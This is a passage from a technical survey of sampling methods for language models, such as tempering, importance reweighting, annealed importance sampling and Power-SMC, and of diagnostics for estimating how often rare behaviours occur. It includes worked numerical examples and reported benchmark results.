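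Hot samples can be much better than ordinary ones for measuring rare behaviours. Suppose a behaviour occurs exactly when the first six tokens are all rare ones. Its probability is 1 in a million under the model and about 1 in 4,100 at temperature 2. A hundred thousand ordinary samples would probably contain no examples. The same number of hot samples would contain about 24, and weighting each by 0.4⁶ = 0.0041 would give an estimate of the probability to within about 20 per cent.

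Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a sample-size threshold for rare events, based on the KL divergence of the target restricted to the event. Here the threshold is about 4,100 hot samples if the weights cover only the first six tokens, and 3.7 million if they cover all 100.

The shortcut does not work for the power distribution, because the probability that distribution gives to the beginning of a sequence depends on all possible continuations. The shortcut also requires the user to know which tokens determine the behaviour, and all of them matter if a label depends on the final answer.

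### Texts with a sampling probability of zero

Many systems remove improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Either rule can give zero sampling probability to a text that has positive probability under the target. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the text never appears in the sample.

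*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) uses importance sampling to generate sentences with a prescribed grammatical structure. The sampling distribution must give positive probability to every text that has positive probability under the target. If it misses one, the paper calls the result a "false zero", which more samples cannot fix.

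If the filter removes only 1 per cent of the probability at every position, the texts that can still be sampled hold 37 per cent of the model's probability at 100 tokens and 0.7 per cent at 500. In the two-token example, top-p sampling at temperature 1 with a limit of 0.9 would remove the rare token everywhere, so the sampler would write the same text every time. All weights would be equal and the effective sample size would be at its maximum, even though that text has a probability of only 0.003 per cent under the model.

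One option is to include top-p filtering in the definition of the target. Xefteri and colleagues note that one may apply the filter to the model's distribution before conditioning it. This is suitable for studying how a deployed system behaves with its filter on, but estimating the unfiltered model's proportions requires at least some samples drawn without the filter.

### Errors in the log-probabilities

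Reweighting also depends on accurate log-probabilities. Rounding can distort them, and so can generating a text with one program and scoring it with another. The weight contains their sum over all tokens, so the errors accumulate.

If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02 per token, the error in the log-weight of a 500-token text has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √500 = 0.45. If the errors are roughly normal, this lowers the effective sample size by about 18%, which is tolerable. At 0.1 per token, the standard deviation of the log-weight error rises to 2.2, and the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 150.

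Systematic errors are more dangerous because they grow in proportion to length. An error that is the same for every text of equal length cancels in the self-normalised estimate. But if the weights of code answers are too high by 1 per cent per token and those of prose answers are correct, code at 500 tokens appears about 145 times too common relative to prose. Scoring a few hundred texts with both the generating program and a more precise one would show whether the errors differ between behaviours.

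### Smaller temperature gaps

The most direct remedy is to sample closer to the target. The table shows how quickly this lowers the cost in the 0.9/0.1 example.

| Exponent β | Temperature | Mean squared weight, 100 tokens | Mean squared weight, 500 tokens | exp(D), 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 5.8 | 6,300 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 53 | 4 × 10⁸ | 10 |
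| 0.5 | 2 | 83,500 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,400 |

Raising β towards 1 reduces exploration. At β = 0.9, the behaviour that needs six rare tokens is only 3 times as common as under the model, compared with 244 times at β = 0.5.

*Leave Pima Indians alone* (2015) describes how to choose the gap automatically, using bisection to find the exponent at which the effective sample size equals a fixed fraction of the number of samples. For a fraction of one half, the exponent in the example is about 0.87 with 100 tokens and 0.94 with 500. The gap is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the length, so crossing a wide range of temperatures takes many steps. Annealed importance sampling, covered in the next section, takes these steps one after another.

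*Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses the same ratio to identify temperatures at which simple reweighting is likely to be unstable.

### Importance tempering

A ladder already contains rungs close to the target, and their texts would otherwise go to waste. Gramacy, Samworth and King (2007), in *Importance Tempering*, reweight the samples from every rung and combine the results. They developed the method for simulated tempering, in which a single chain moves up and down the ladder, but it also applies to parallel chains:

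1. For each rung i, give every sample the weight π(x)^(1−β_i), where π is the target and has exponent 1.
2. Compute a separate self-normalised estimate from each rung.
3. Average these estimates, giving each rung a share proportional to the effective sample size of its weights.

These shares maximise the effective sample size of the combined estimate. Gramacy and colleagues prove that this maximum is at worst slightly below the sum of the rungs' effective sample sizes.

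Pooling all the weighted samples into one large average can give very poor estimates because the weights from different rungs are not on the same scale. Multiplying π by an arbitrary constant c should not affect the estimate, but it multiplies the weights on rung i by c^(1−β_i) and so changes how much each rung contributes.

| Problem | Effective samples, target rung only | One large average | Importance tempering |
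|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two normal distributions | 2,535 | 17,779 | 22,913 |
| Motorcycle accident data | 3,732 | 285 | 9,338 |
| Two-dimensional exponential data | 12,436 | 654 | 21,778 |
| Survival of shags (seabirds) | 248,158 | 5.43 | 612,026 |

In the shag study, a few large weights from hot rungs reduced the large average to the equivalent of five samples. Importance tempering gave about two and a half times as many effective samples as the target rung alone. These figures don't account for correlation between successive states of the chain, so all three methods produced fewer independent samples than this.

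For some quantities, reweighting moderately tempered samples gives a better estimate than using the same number of samples from the target. Gramacy and colleagues show this for the mean of a normal distribution, where the best exponent β lies between 1/2 and 1. As β approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit.

Reweighting recovers fewer effective samples when the texts are long. In the 0.9/0.1 example with 100 tokens, a thousand texts each at β = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would add about 650, 170 and 19 effective samples to a thousand from the model. The ladders used for language models yield even fewer. If the log-weights are normally distributed, a thousand samples from a neighbouring rung provide about 400 effective samples when the swap acceptance rate is 50 per cent, but only about 40 when it is 20 per cent. The Qwen3-8B ladder for MATH500 had an average acceptance rate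 of 20 per cent, so reweighting its hot chains would add little.

### Pooling all rungs

Importance tempering treats a hot text as if only its own rung could have produced it. The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which Shirts and Chodera (2008) introduced in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, compares each text with the whole ladder instead. If rung k has N_k samples and its distribution is q_k(x)/c_k with an unknown constant c_k, the weight of a text from any rung is

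W(x) = [q(x)/c] ÷ [N₁ q₁(x)/c₁ + … + N_K q_K(x)/c_K],

where q(x)/c is the target. The denominator is the expected frequency of the text in the pooled sample, so it no longer matters which rung produced it.

The constants c_k are set so that the weights for each rung add up to 1. One starts with a guess, calculates the weights, updates each c_k to bring its sum to 1, and repeats until the values settle. Only the ratios of the constants matter. For power distributions, q_k(x) is p(x)^β_k, so the calculation needs only the stored log-probability of each text.

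Pooling avoids the failure of the large average. If the target is a rung with N samples, its own term in the denominator keeps every weight at or below 1/N, so the effective sample size cannot fall below N, however hot the other rungs are. In the 100-token example, if we pooled a thousand texts from the model with a thousand at temperature 2, the hot texts would get almost no weight and would barely affect the estimate.

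Shirts and Chodera tested the method on measurements of a DNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself, under 16 pulling forces. For one force, the pooled estimate had error bars more than ten times smaller in the poorly sampled region than an estimate from that force's data alone.

The method is more complicated and needs stronger assumptions. It has the lowest variance of any known estimator only in the limit of large samples. Its error formula also assumes that the samples are uncorrelated, so Shirts and Chodera thin each chain first. In *Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis*, Li, Van Koten and colleagues (2022) derive an error estimate for correlated chains and find that slow decorrelation at individual temperatures contributes considerably to the total error. In a hot-to-cold ladder over texts, the slow chain is likely to be a cold one that rarely changes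 strategy.

MBAR can also estimate results at exponents for which no chain ran. *Simulations of DNA-origami self-assembly reveal design-dependent nucleation barriers* (2022) uses it on replica-exchange simulations and warns that such estimates work only if the new weights do not depend on poorly sampled states. If swaps rarely cross a gap in the ladder, estimates that pool samples from both sides of the gap will also have large errors.

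### Flattening the weights

Another option is to make the weights more equal by raising them to a power s between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the correction is complete and at s = 0 there is none. For samples from a power distribution with exponent β and a target with exponent 1, the flattened weight is

w(x)^s = p(x)^(s(1−β)),

which is the exact weight for a target with exponent β + s(1−β). Flattening therefore replaces the target with a hotter one.

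In the 0.9/0.1 example with β = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the new exponent is 0.75. With weights rescaled to average 1, the mean squared weight for 100 tokens falls from 83,500 to 61. But as the number of samples grows, the estimated share of rare tokens approaches 16 per cent instead of the correct 10 per cent. It would be more honest to report the result as an estimate for β = 0.75.

In *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026) flatten weights when fitting an approximation to a distribution over regression models. With N samples and α = 1 − s, they bound the error by a constant times √(α + 1/(Nα)). More flattening increases the first term and reduces the second. The bound is tightest when α is proportional to 1/√N. It then shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. This worst-case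 bound applies to their fitted approximation and not to reweighted texts, but the trade-off is the same. In *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also temper weights adaptively, to reduce noise while training a sampler. Bias may be acceptable in an intermediate training result, but in a reported frequency it directly changes the answer.

### Truncated and Pareto-smoothed weights

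Truncation, unlike flattening, changes only the largest weights. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule by Ionides that caps each weight at √n times the average weight. This guarantees a finite variance under weak conditions, but it biases the result against the texts that the sampler most under-represents. With a thousand hot texts of 20 tokens, the cap is about 32 and affects only texts with no rare tokens, whose weight is 38. The estimated share of such texts drops from the correct 12.2 per cent to about 10.2. The rule can also fail when one enormous weight raises the average, and with it the cap, so far that other large weights are not truncated.

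Vehtari and colleagues propose a gentler correction, Pareto smoothing, which uses the pattern of the large weights to replace them with less erratic values:

1. Take the M largest of the n weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n. For a thousand samples, M is about 95.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution. Its estimated shape parameter k̂ measures how heavy the tail is.
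3. Replace the M weights with the values expected at their ranks under the fitted distribution.
4. Cap the new weights at the largest original weight.

For correlated samples from a chain, the method uses more of the largest weights and lowers the effective sample size accordingly.

The shape parameter can also be used to detect unreliable estimates. A tail with shape k has finite moments only up to order 1/k, so the variance is infinite above k = 1/2 and the mean is infinite above k = 1. Vehtari and colleagues found no sudden breakdown at 1/2. Taking ten times as many independent samples from the target reduces the variance tenfold, while with Pareto smoothing the reduction was about 7-fold at k̂ = 0.5 and 4-fold at k̂ = 0.7. They recommend a warning above 0.7, where the error estimates also become unreliable. The newer software documentation *pareto smooth* lowers the threshold for small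 effective sample sizes.

*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) points out that k̂ does not depend on unknown constants, so it can be used for power distributions, and that a negative k means the weights have an upper limit. For texts of limited length, the weights always have such a limit when the sampling distribution covers the target. In the 100-token example it is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. But k̂ describes only the tail that the samples have reached, and a thousand hot texts in that example would typically give a value well above 1. In one test by Vehtari and colleagues, k̂ fell from 0.64 with 100 samples to −0.28 with many more, once the largest weights had levelled off.

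Smoothing had the smallest error in nearly all of the simulations, but these had at most 64 dimensions. All the methods eventually failed as dimensions were added, even though the sampling distribution was only slightly shifted and narrowed. For texts of several hundred tokens, k̂ is therefore more useful for rejecting a bad reweighted estimate than smoothing is for correcting it. A low k̂ is weaker evidence that an estimate is good, because it cannot detect texts that a top-p filter removed or a mode that no sample reached.

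## Annealed importance sampling and resampling along the way

In the example with 100 tokens, reweighting from β = 0.5 to β = 1 leaves about one effective sample in 83,500, while reweighting from 0.9 to 1 leaves two in three. Annealed importance sampling replaces one large change in β with many small steps. Between steps, it applies local moves that adapt each text to the new distribution.

### The algorithm

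Let f₀, f₁, …, f_n be the unnormalised distributions along the schedule, from the easy one to the target. Their normalising constants are Z₀, …, Z_n, and π_k = f_k/Z_k. One run works as follows:

1. Draw x₀ exactly from π₀ and set the weight w to 1.
2. Multiply w by f₁(x₀)/f₀(x₀).
3. Make one or more local moves that leave π₁ unchanged. The result is x₁.
4. Multiply w by f₂(x₁)/f₁(x₁), make local moves under π₂, and continue in this way along the schedule.
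5. Stop after multiplying w by f_n(x_{n−1})/f_{n−1}(x_{n−1}), and return the particle x_{n−1} with its weight w.

Many independent runs give many weighted particles, and the weighted average Σ w a / Σ w estimates any quantity a under the target. For power distributions, the weight depends only on log-probabilities:

log w = Σ (β_k − β_{k−1}) · log p(x_{k−1}).

If the path tempers only a reward r, then r(x) takes the place of log p(x).

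Neal points out that the partial products are valid weights for the intermediate distributions, so one set of runs gives estimates at every temperature on the schedule. Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020) used this in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* to measure how accurately image generators can reproduce a picture from a given amount of stored information. They got the whole curve of accuracy against stored information with roughly the computation previously needed for a single point.

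### Why the weights are correct

The probability that a run ends at a given text is a sum over every route that leads there, which nobody can compute. Neal's derivation avoids the sum by weighting the whole route. A run takes the route x₀, …, x_{n−1} with probability

Q = π₀(x₀) · T₁(x₀ → x₁) · … · T_{n−1}(x_{n−2} → x_{n−1}),

where T_k(x → x′) is the probability that the local moves at step k turn x into x′. Now imagine a run in the opposite direction, which starts from an exact sample of the target and reverses the moves one by one:

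P = π_n(x_{n−1}) · T̃_{n−1}(x_{n−1} → x_{n−2}) · … · T̃₁(x₁ → x₀),

with T̃_k(x′ → x) = T_k(x → x′) · f_k(x) / f_k(x′).

The probabilities of the reversed moves add up to 1 because T_k leaves π_k unchanged. Under P, the text x_{n−1} therefore follows the target exactly, and weighting each route by P/Q gives correct averages for the text at its end. The T factors cancel in this ratio, which leaves

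P/Q = (Z₀/Z_n) · [f₁(x₀)/f₀(x₀)] · [f₂(x₁)/f₁(x₁)] · … · [f_n(x_{n−1})/f_{n−1}(x_{n−1})] = (Z₀/Z_n) · w.

The expected value of P/Q is Σ Q · (P/Q) = Σ P = 1, so the expected value of w is exactly Z_n/Z₀.

This proof does not require the chains to reach equilibrium at any step. If the local moves did nothing, every x_k would equal x₀ and the product would reduce to f_n(x₀)/f₀(x₀), the ordinary one-step weight. Sohl-Dickstein and Culpepper (2012) stress in *Hamiltonian Annealed Importance Sampling for partition function estimation* that poor mixing leaves the estimate of the constant unbiased but can increase its variance. Estimates of shares, such as the proportion of code answers, are ratios of two weighted sums, so they have a small bias that disappears as the number of runs grows.

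Sometimes the normalising constant is the quantity of interest. If f₀ is a normalised distribution over emails and f_n is f₀ multiplied by a filter's fraud probability for each email, Z_n/Z₀ is the average fraud probability the filter assigns to emails drawn from f₀.

### Twenty small steps

In the 100-token example, a schedule with 20 equal steps from β = 0.5 to β = 1 raises the exponent by 0.025 each time. Suppose the local moves bring the particles to equilibrium at every step. Successive states are then independent, and the mean squared weight of a run is the product of the mean squares of its steps. With Z(β) = 0.9^β + 0.1^β for one token, a step from β to β + δ contributes

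[Z(β) · Z(β + 2δ) / Z(β + δ)²]¹⁰⁰.

This factor is 1.057 for the first step and 1.028 for the last, and the product over all 20 steps is 2.25. The expected effective sample size is 1/2.25 of the sample, or 44.5 per cent.

| Steps | Mean squared weight | Expected ESS | Average error of log w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83,500 | 0.001% | −9.2 |
| 5 | 21 | 4.7% | −1.7 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 20% | −0.83 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 44.5% | −0.41 |
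| 40 | 1.50 | 66% | −0.21 |

Going from 20 to 40 steps doubles the computation but raises the effective sample size by only half. More generally, let d be the distance used earlier for swap acceptance, the integral of the standard deviation of log p from one exponent to the other. With n well-placed steps, the effective sample size is about exp(−d²/n) times the number of samples, so the effective sample size per step is highest when n = d². Here d is 4.0, which gives about 16 steps.

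Real models would need far longer schedules. The swap rates of Qwen3-8B on MATH500 suggested a standard deviation of about 10 for log p. The distance from the model itself to β = 2.9 would then be roughly 19 to 28, depending on how the standard deviation changes with β. Each particle would need about 360 to 770 steps, and each step would rewrite part of the text at least once. A ladder would not obviously take less computation over this range, since by the earlier formula a replica on 12 rungs with 20 per cent acceptance needs 540 ordered sweeps for one round trip.

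### When particles cannot cross between modes

These figures assume that the particles reach equilibrium across the whole distribution, including between modes. In the earlier example, behaviour A is a single text with probability 0.5, and behaviour B is 1,000 texts with probability 0.0005 each. At β = 0.5, only 3 per cent of the particles start in A. If particles can cross freely between the two behaviours, more of them move into A as β rises, and 20 steps give an effective sample size of 92 per cent.

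If particles cannot cross between A and B, every particle in A ends with a weight of 0.71 and every particle in B with a weight of 0.022, no matter how many steps the schedule has. The effective sample size is 12 per cent, the same as with one-step reweighting.

The weights still correct the proportions. Of 1,000 particles, about 31 are in A and 969 in B, and each group has a total weight of about 22. But the estimated share of A has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a thousand independent samples from the target. With only 100 particles, about one experiment in 23 would start with none in A. All the weights in that experiment would be equal, and the estimated share of A would be zero.

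Symmetric targets avoid this difficulty. In *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm*, Prat Pou, Romero and colleagues (2026) annealed Ising models, which are grids of variables that each point up or down. Below a critical temperature, most of the variables point the same way. The two resulting modes are mirror images and have equal shares of the probability at every temperature, so no particle needs to cross between them. Annealing with 4,096 particles and 4,096 steps put the critical temperature of the two-dimensional model at 2.267 ± 0.001, close to the exact 2.269. At low temperatures, it was also more accurate than two samplers that each ran at a single temperature. Those samplers made 4,096 warm-up steps and then collected 4,096 samples. If the samples came from one chain, annealing used about 2,000 times as many updates.

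### Simulated annealing has no weights

Simulated annealing also lowers the temperature step by step, but it keeps no weights. In the example, if the particles cannot cross between A and B, it would return A 3 per cent of the time, although A has 50 per cent of the target probability.

*Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds annealing to the sampler of Karan and Du. It tests models on questions that require predicting a person's actions from their beliefs or inferring the beliefs from the actions. The paper states that the annealed samples do not come from any fixed target distribution. These samples therefore cannot show how common a line of reasoning is under the model or any sharpened version of it.

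Adding weights to an annealing run that starts from ordinary generation and uses exact local moves would take almost no extra work. The sampler would only have to add (β_k − β_{k−1}) · log p(x) to a running total whenever it changed the exponent.

### Bounding the constant from both sides

Normalising constants can be extremely small or large, so people usually report their logarithms. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is biased low. For example, a weight that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 averages 1, but its logarithm averages −0.83, below the true value of 0. Large overestimates are also rare because weights are never negative, which means an unbiased estimate has at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding ten times the true value.

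If every step equilibrates, the average error of log w is minus the sum of the KL divergences of each π_{k−1} from the next distribution π_k. *Adaptive Annealed Importance Sampling with Constant Rate Progress* (Goshtasbpour, Cohen and Perez-Cruz, 2023) takes this result from earlier work. The last column of the table above shows this error. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and averaging the weights of several runs before taking the logarithm reduces it further.

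Running the procedure backwards from an exact sample of the target gives an unbiased estimate of Z₀/Z_n. The logarithm of this estimate is also too low on average, so its negative is, on average, an upper bound on log(Z_n/Z₀). Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams combine the two directions in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015). In the 100-token example, the true value is −23.50. The two bounds average −23.91 and −23.09 with 20 steps, and −32.7 and −16.3 with one step.

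An exact sample from the target is hard to get. Grosse and colleagues get one by simulating the data. They draw parameters from the prior, then generate a dataset from those parameters. The parameters are then an exact sample from the posterior given that dataset. They know of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data, so results on simulated data can only indicate how well a sampler would do on similar real problems.

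The same construction works for a classifier at β = 1. If we draw an email from the reference distribution and then draw a label from the classifier's probabilities for that email, the email is an exact sample from the target for that label. For a rare label, this takes as many draws as rejection sampling. No such construction is available for a sharpened language model.

The gap between the bounds is also useful because, on average, it is at least as large as the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the target. In the example with A and B, when particles never cross between them, the bounds average −3.69 and −2.07 around a true value of −3.14, and more steps do not bring them closer. But a single pair of runs can be misleading. In almost half of all pairs, both runs stay in B and return −3.80, so the gap is zero even though both estimates are wrong.

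### A convergence theorem for several modes

*Convergence of Langevin AIS for Multimodal Distributions* (Agarwal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, annealing can avoid the exponentially long time needed to cross a barrier. The target distribution is proportional to exp(−U(x)/ε), where U is an energy with two wells and ε is the temperature. The local moves follow Langevin dynamics, which combines downhill drift in U with random noise. Without annealing, the time the chain takes to move between wells grows exponentially in 1/ε.

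In the theorem, the annealing steps are equally spaced in 1/ε, and their number grows in proportion to 1/ε. The time spent on each step also grows roughly as 1/ε, and the number of runs depends on the required accuracy but not on ε. The total computing time is therefore proportional to 1/ε². Doubling the height of the barrier multiplies this time by about four, whereas it roughly squares the time needed by the chain without annealing. The effective sample size stays above a fixed fraction of the number of runs, however low the temperature.

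The theorem makes strong assumptions. The variables must be continuous and lie in a periodic box, the energy must be smooth, and the wells must have equal or nearly equal depth, though there can be more than two. The estimate of the computation required leaves out the error from simulating Langevin dynamics in discrete steps, and the proof does not show how its constants grow with the number of dimensions.

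The problem of shifting proportions largely disappears when two wells are equally deep. Their shares settle at fixed values as the temperature falls, so particles that can no longer cross between them are still in roughly the right proportions. For texts, two behaviours would be equally deep if their most probable texts had the same probability. In the example with A and B, these probabilities differ by a factor of 1,000.

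For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues cite bounds of roughly 1/ε⁴ for a method with resampling and 1/ε¹¹ for parallel tempering. These are upper bounds from different proofs, so they do not show which method is faster. The paper also shows how loose such bounds can be. It proves only about 1/ε⁴ for a version that rescales all weights to sum to one after every step. But rescaling by a common factor does not change the final shares, so the versions with and without rescaling return the same estimates.

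### Adaptive schedules

If every step equilibrates, the best long schedule covers the same distance d/n in each step, which is also the spacing that equalises swap acceptance on a ladder. In the 100-token example, it would improve very little on equal steps in β, because the standard deviation of log p falls only from 9.5 to 6.6 along the way.

When nobody knows the right spacing in advance, the particles can determine it during the run. The usual approach repeats the effective-sample-size search from the preceding section at every step. Goshtasbpour and colleagues replace the search with a formula. If s is the position on the geometric path from 0 to 1, and V is the variance of log(target/current distribution) among the particles, their basic schedule advances s at a rate proportional to

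(1 − s) / V.

This schedule reduces the KL divergence to the target at a constant rate. It moves slowly at first, when the particles are far from the target. The geometric path is provably the best greedy choice, meaning that it reduces this divergence as fast as possible at every moment.

An adaptive schedule depends on the regions the particles have visited. Goshtasbpour and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule is less sensitive to modes the particles have not explored, although it covered all modes of their test distributions. The proof that the estimate of the normalising constant is unbiased also no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed schedule. Choosing the schedule in a pilot run and then starting again with new particles makes the proof valid again.

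### Resampling

Weights become more unequal as a run proceeds, and the sampler may spend most of its time on particles with very little weight. To reduce this waste, the sampler resamples when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, often half the number of particles. It draws a new set of particles from the current one, so that the expected number of copies of each particle is proportional to its weight, and then makes all weights equal. With this step, annealed importance sampling becomes a form of sequential Monte Carlo.

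Resampling lets the proportions of modes change without any particle crossing a barrier. In the example with A and B, the 31 particles in A would become about 500 by the end of the schedule, and the effective sample size would be close to 1,000. But the 500 particles in A descend from only 31 ancestors, so the uncertainty about A's share is still at least as large as before, and the effective sample size after resampling does not reflect it.

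For language models, the schedule can run over tokens instead of temperatures. Particles are partial texts, and each step adds a token to each particle and updates its weight. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this method to sample from products and other combinations of models. They illustrate the need for it by combining two GPT-2 prompts, one about a favourite physicist and one about a favourite author. Multiplying the probabilities of complete answers favours "Carl Sagan", while multiplying and rescaling token by token favours "a great guy". Across 200 answers, the first score had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's probabilities for a prompt that asked for a physicist and author, and the second had a correlation of 0.09. On their text generation tasks, more particles sometimes improved the results.

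A partial text may look good and still have only poor continuations. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which researchers applied to language models in 2024, trains a function to predict how well each partial text can be completed. The sampler includes that prediction in the weights, so it can drop unpromising texts earlier.

### Power-SMC

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo to sample from the power distribution without such a function. The intermediate targets are p(x₁…x_t)^β for longer and longer prefixes. When the sampler draws the next token v from a distribution q, it multiplies the particle's weight by p(v)^β / q(v), where both probabilities are conditional on the text so far.

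Token temperature 1/β is the best choice of q if the sampler does not look ahead. The average of the weight factor is Σ p(v)^β for any q. If q(v) is proportional to p(v)^β, the factor equals this average for every token, so the choice of token adds no variance to the weights. No other q makes the factor constant.

The remaining spread comes from differences between the texts. Before any resampling, the log-weight of a text is

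log w = (1 − β) · Σ H_β, where H_β = log(Σ p(v)^β) / (1 − β)

is the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution, and the outer sum runs over all positions. Rényi entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and here it is higher when more tokens are plausible. At β = 4, a text that passes through one more even choice between two tokens than its rival has an eighth of the rival's weight.

If the full exponent is applied from the start, these differences can eliminate most particles within the first few dozen tokens. Azizi and colleagues therefore start at β = 1 and raise the exponent in equal steps to 4 over the first 100 tokens. Each time β increases from β_old to β_new, they add (β_new − β_old) · log p(text so far) to each particle's log-weight. These additions sum to what the full exponent would have given from the start, so the final target is unchanged.

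The experiments use 64 particles and check every 64 tokens whether the effective sample size has dropped below 32. At the end, the sampler returns one text, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and the time per problem as a multiple of ordinary generation.

| Model | Token temperature 1/4 | Markov chain | Power-SMC | Time, Markov chain | Time, Power-SMC |
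|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 70.6% | 71.5% | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 47.8% | 50.8% | 51.4% | 16.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 19.3 | 1.6 |

Across four models and four benchmarks, Power-SMC was the most accurate method without extra training in 13 of 16 cases, and the three exceptions were all on GPQA. It also beat best-of-64 in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 12.2 points.

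Some of the comparisons are less reliable than they look. For the first three models, the MATH500 scores for the Markov chain and for token temperature are identical to those Karan and Du published, so they may not be new runs. On HumanEval, ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B scores 64.0 per cent here and 32.9 per cent in Karan and Du's paper, yet the model trained with GRPO scores 56.1 per cent in both. The claimed 22-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval may therefore come from a difference in grading. On MATH500, GRPO was ahead by about 2 points.

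Power-SMC is much faster than the Markov chain when the hardware has spare capacity. Across all benchmarks, it took 0.8 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation, while the chain took 10 to 43 times as long. But 64 particles generate about 64 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, and Karan and Du's chain needed only about nine times as many for an average answer. Power-SMC is faster when one user is waiting for one answer because its particles run in parallel, while the chain's steps must run in sequence. On a server that is already fully occupied, it could be the less efficient method. Memory is a smaller problem, because copies of a text share their cache until they diverge. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, peak memory rose from 15.5 to 18.4 GB.

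In two experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removing the gradual increase in β lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 76.2 to 74.0 per cent, and the effective sample size at the first check from 27.5 to 14.5. Without resampling, accuracy was 72.6 per cent. Resampling at every check gave 75.2 per cent, slightly worse than resampling only when needed, perhaps because it discards unusual approaches before it is clear whether they work.

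Resampling considerably reduces variety within a run. In the second experiment, the sampler resampled about seven times per answer, at an average effective sample size of 18. Two particles then have a roughly 1/18 chance of sharing a parent each time, so about a third of all pairs of final texts would share their first 64 tokens, as they would if there were only three independent openings.

Azizi and colleagues instead measured variety between runs, by drawing up to 16 separate answers per problem and counting how often at least one was correct. The curves for Power-SMC and the Markov chain were almost identical and reached about 98 per cent, while GRPO levelled off near 90 per cent. Azizi and colleagues take the match between the first two curves as confirmation that both samplers have the same target. But two samplers can solve the same problems and still use strategies in different proportions.

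Power-SMC can get those proportions wrong, as a two-token example by Zhou and colleagues shows. The branch with a single continuation has 99 per cent of the probability under the power distribution at β = 2, but sampling with token temperature selects it only 1 per cent of the time. In 53 per cent of runs with 64 particles, no particle would take that branch, and neither weighting nor resampling could recover it. Raising β gradually would help, because the model itself takes that branch one time in 11, so about six of the 64 particles would start in it.

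## Detecting missed modes and targets that tempering cannot fix

Suppose a mode holds 5 per cent of the target but only 0.1 per cent of the distribution that produces the samples. A draw from the mode then has a weight of 50, and any other draw has a weight of 0.95. With 500 draws, the most likely outcomes are these:

| Draws from the mode | Probability | Estimated share | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
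| 0 | 61% | 0% | 500 |
| 1 | 30% | 9.5% | 93 |
| 2 | 8% | 17.4% | 60 |

The effective sample size is highest when the sample has missed the mode, and drops as soon as one draw lands in it. The tail diagnostic k̂ does not reveal the missed mode either, because all the weights are then equal. It takes about 3,000 draws to reduce the chance of missing the mode to 5 per cent, and about 22,600 to estimate its share with a standard error of one percentage point.

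Checking whether the weights average 1 would not help much either. Here they average 0.95, but real weights vary more than in this example. With a standard deviation of 1, the average of 500 weights has a standard error of 0.045, nearly as large as the 0.05 shortfall from 1.

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, point out that a diagnostic based on a Markov chain's history cannot detect undiscovered modes unless it uses specialised knowledge of the distribution. The most useful checks therefore use information from outside the run.

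### Starting from known modes

The first check is to start some runs in every known or suspected behaviour. To get a starting text, one can add an instruction such as "answer in code" to the prompt, generate an answer, then run the chain with the original prompt. If runs from different modes end with different frequencies, they have not converged. If they agree, the sampler can move between these modes, but there may be others that nobody suspected.

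Starting many runs from ordinary drafts is an unreliable way to find a rare mode. If the model produces a behaviour 0.1 per cent of the time, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of ten drafts shows it. Woodard and colleagues warn that when every chain in a ladder is in a wide mode, the ladder can take a very large number of steps to find a narrow one.

Annealed importance sampling can also start from known modes. *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (Fan, Pan and McCormick, 2026) does this where each state is a statistical model that groups the treatment combinations of an experiment. It draws some starting states from a list of highly probable models, some from the immediate neighbours of that list, and the rest uniformly from all models. The weights correct for sampling the list more heavily. Because the uniform draws can reach every model,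 the estimates converge to the right values even if the list is incomplete.

Suppose a tenth of the draws in the opening example came from a seed distribution that matches the mode. The mode's share of the draws would rise to about 10 per cent, and its weight would fall to about 0.5. With 500 draws, the standard error of its estimated share would drop from 6.7 to 0.7 percentage points.

For a language model, the starting distribution could be

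0.9 · p(x | original prompt) + 0.1 · p(x | prompt that asks for the behaviour).

One can sample from this mixture and compute the probability of any text under it, which is all that annealing requires. Seeding does not help find a mode that the altered prompt fails to elicit.

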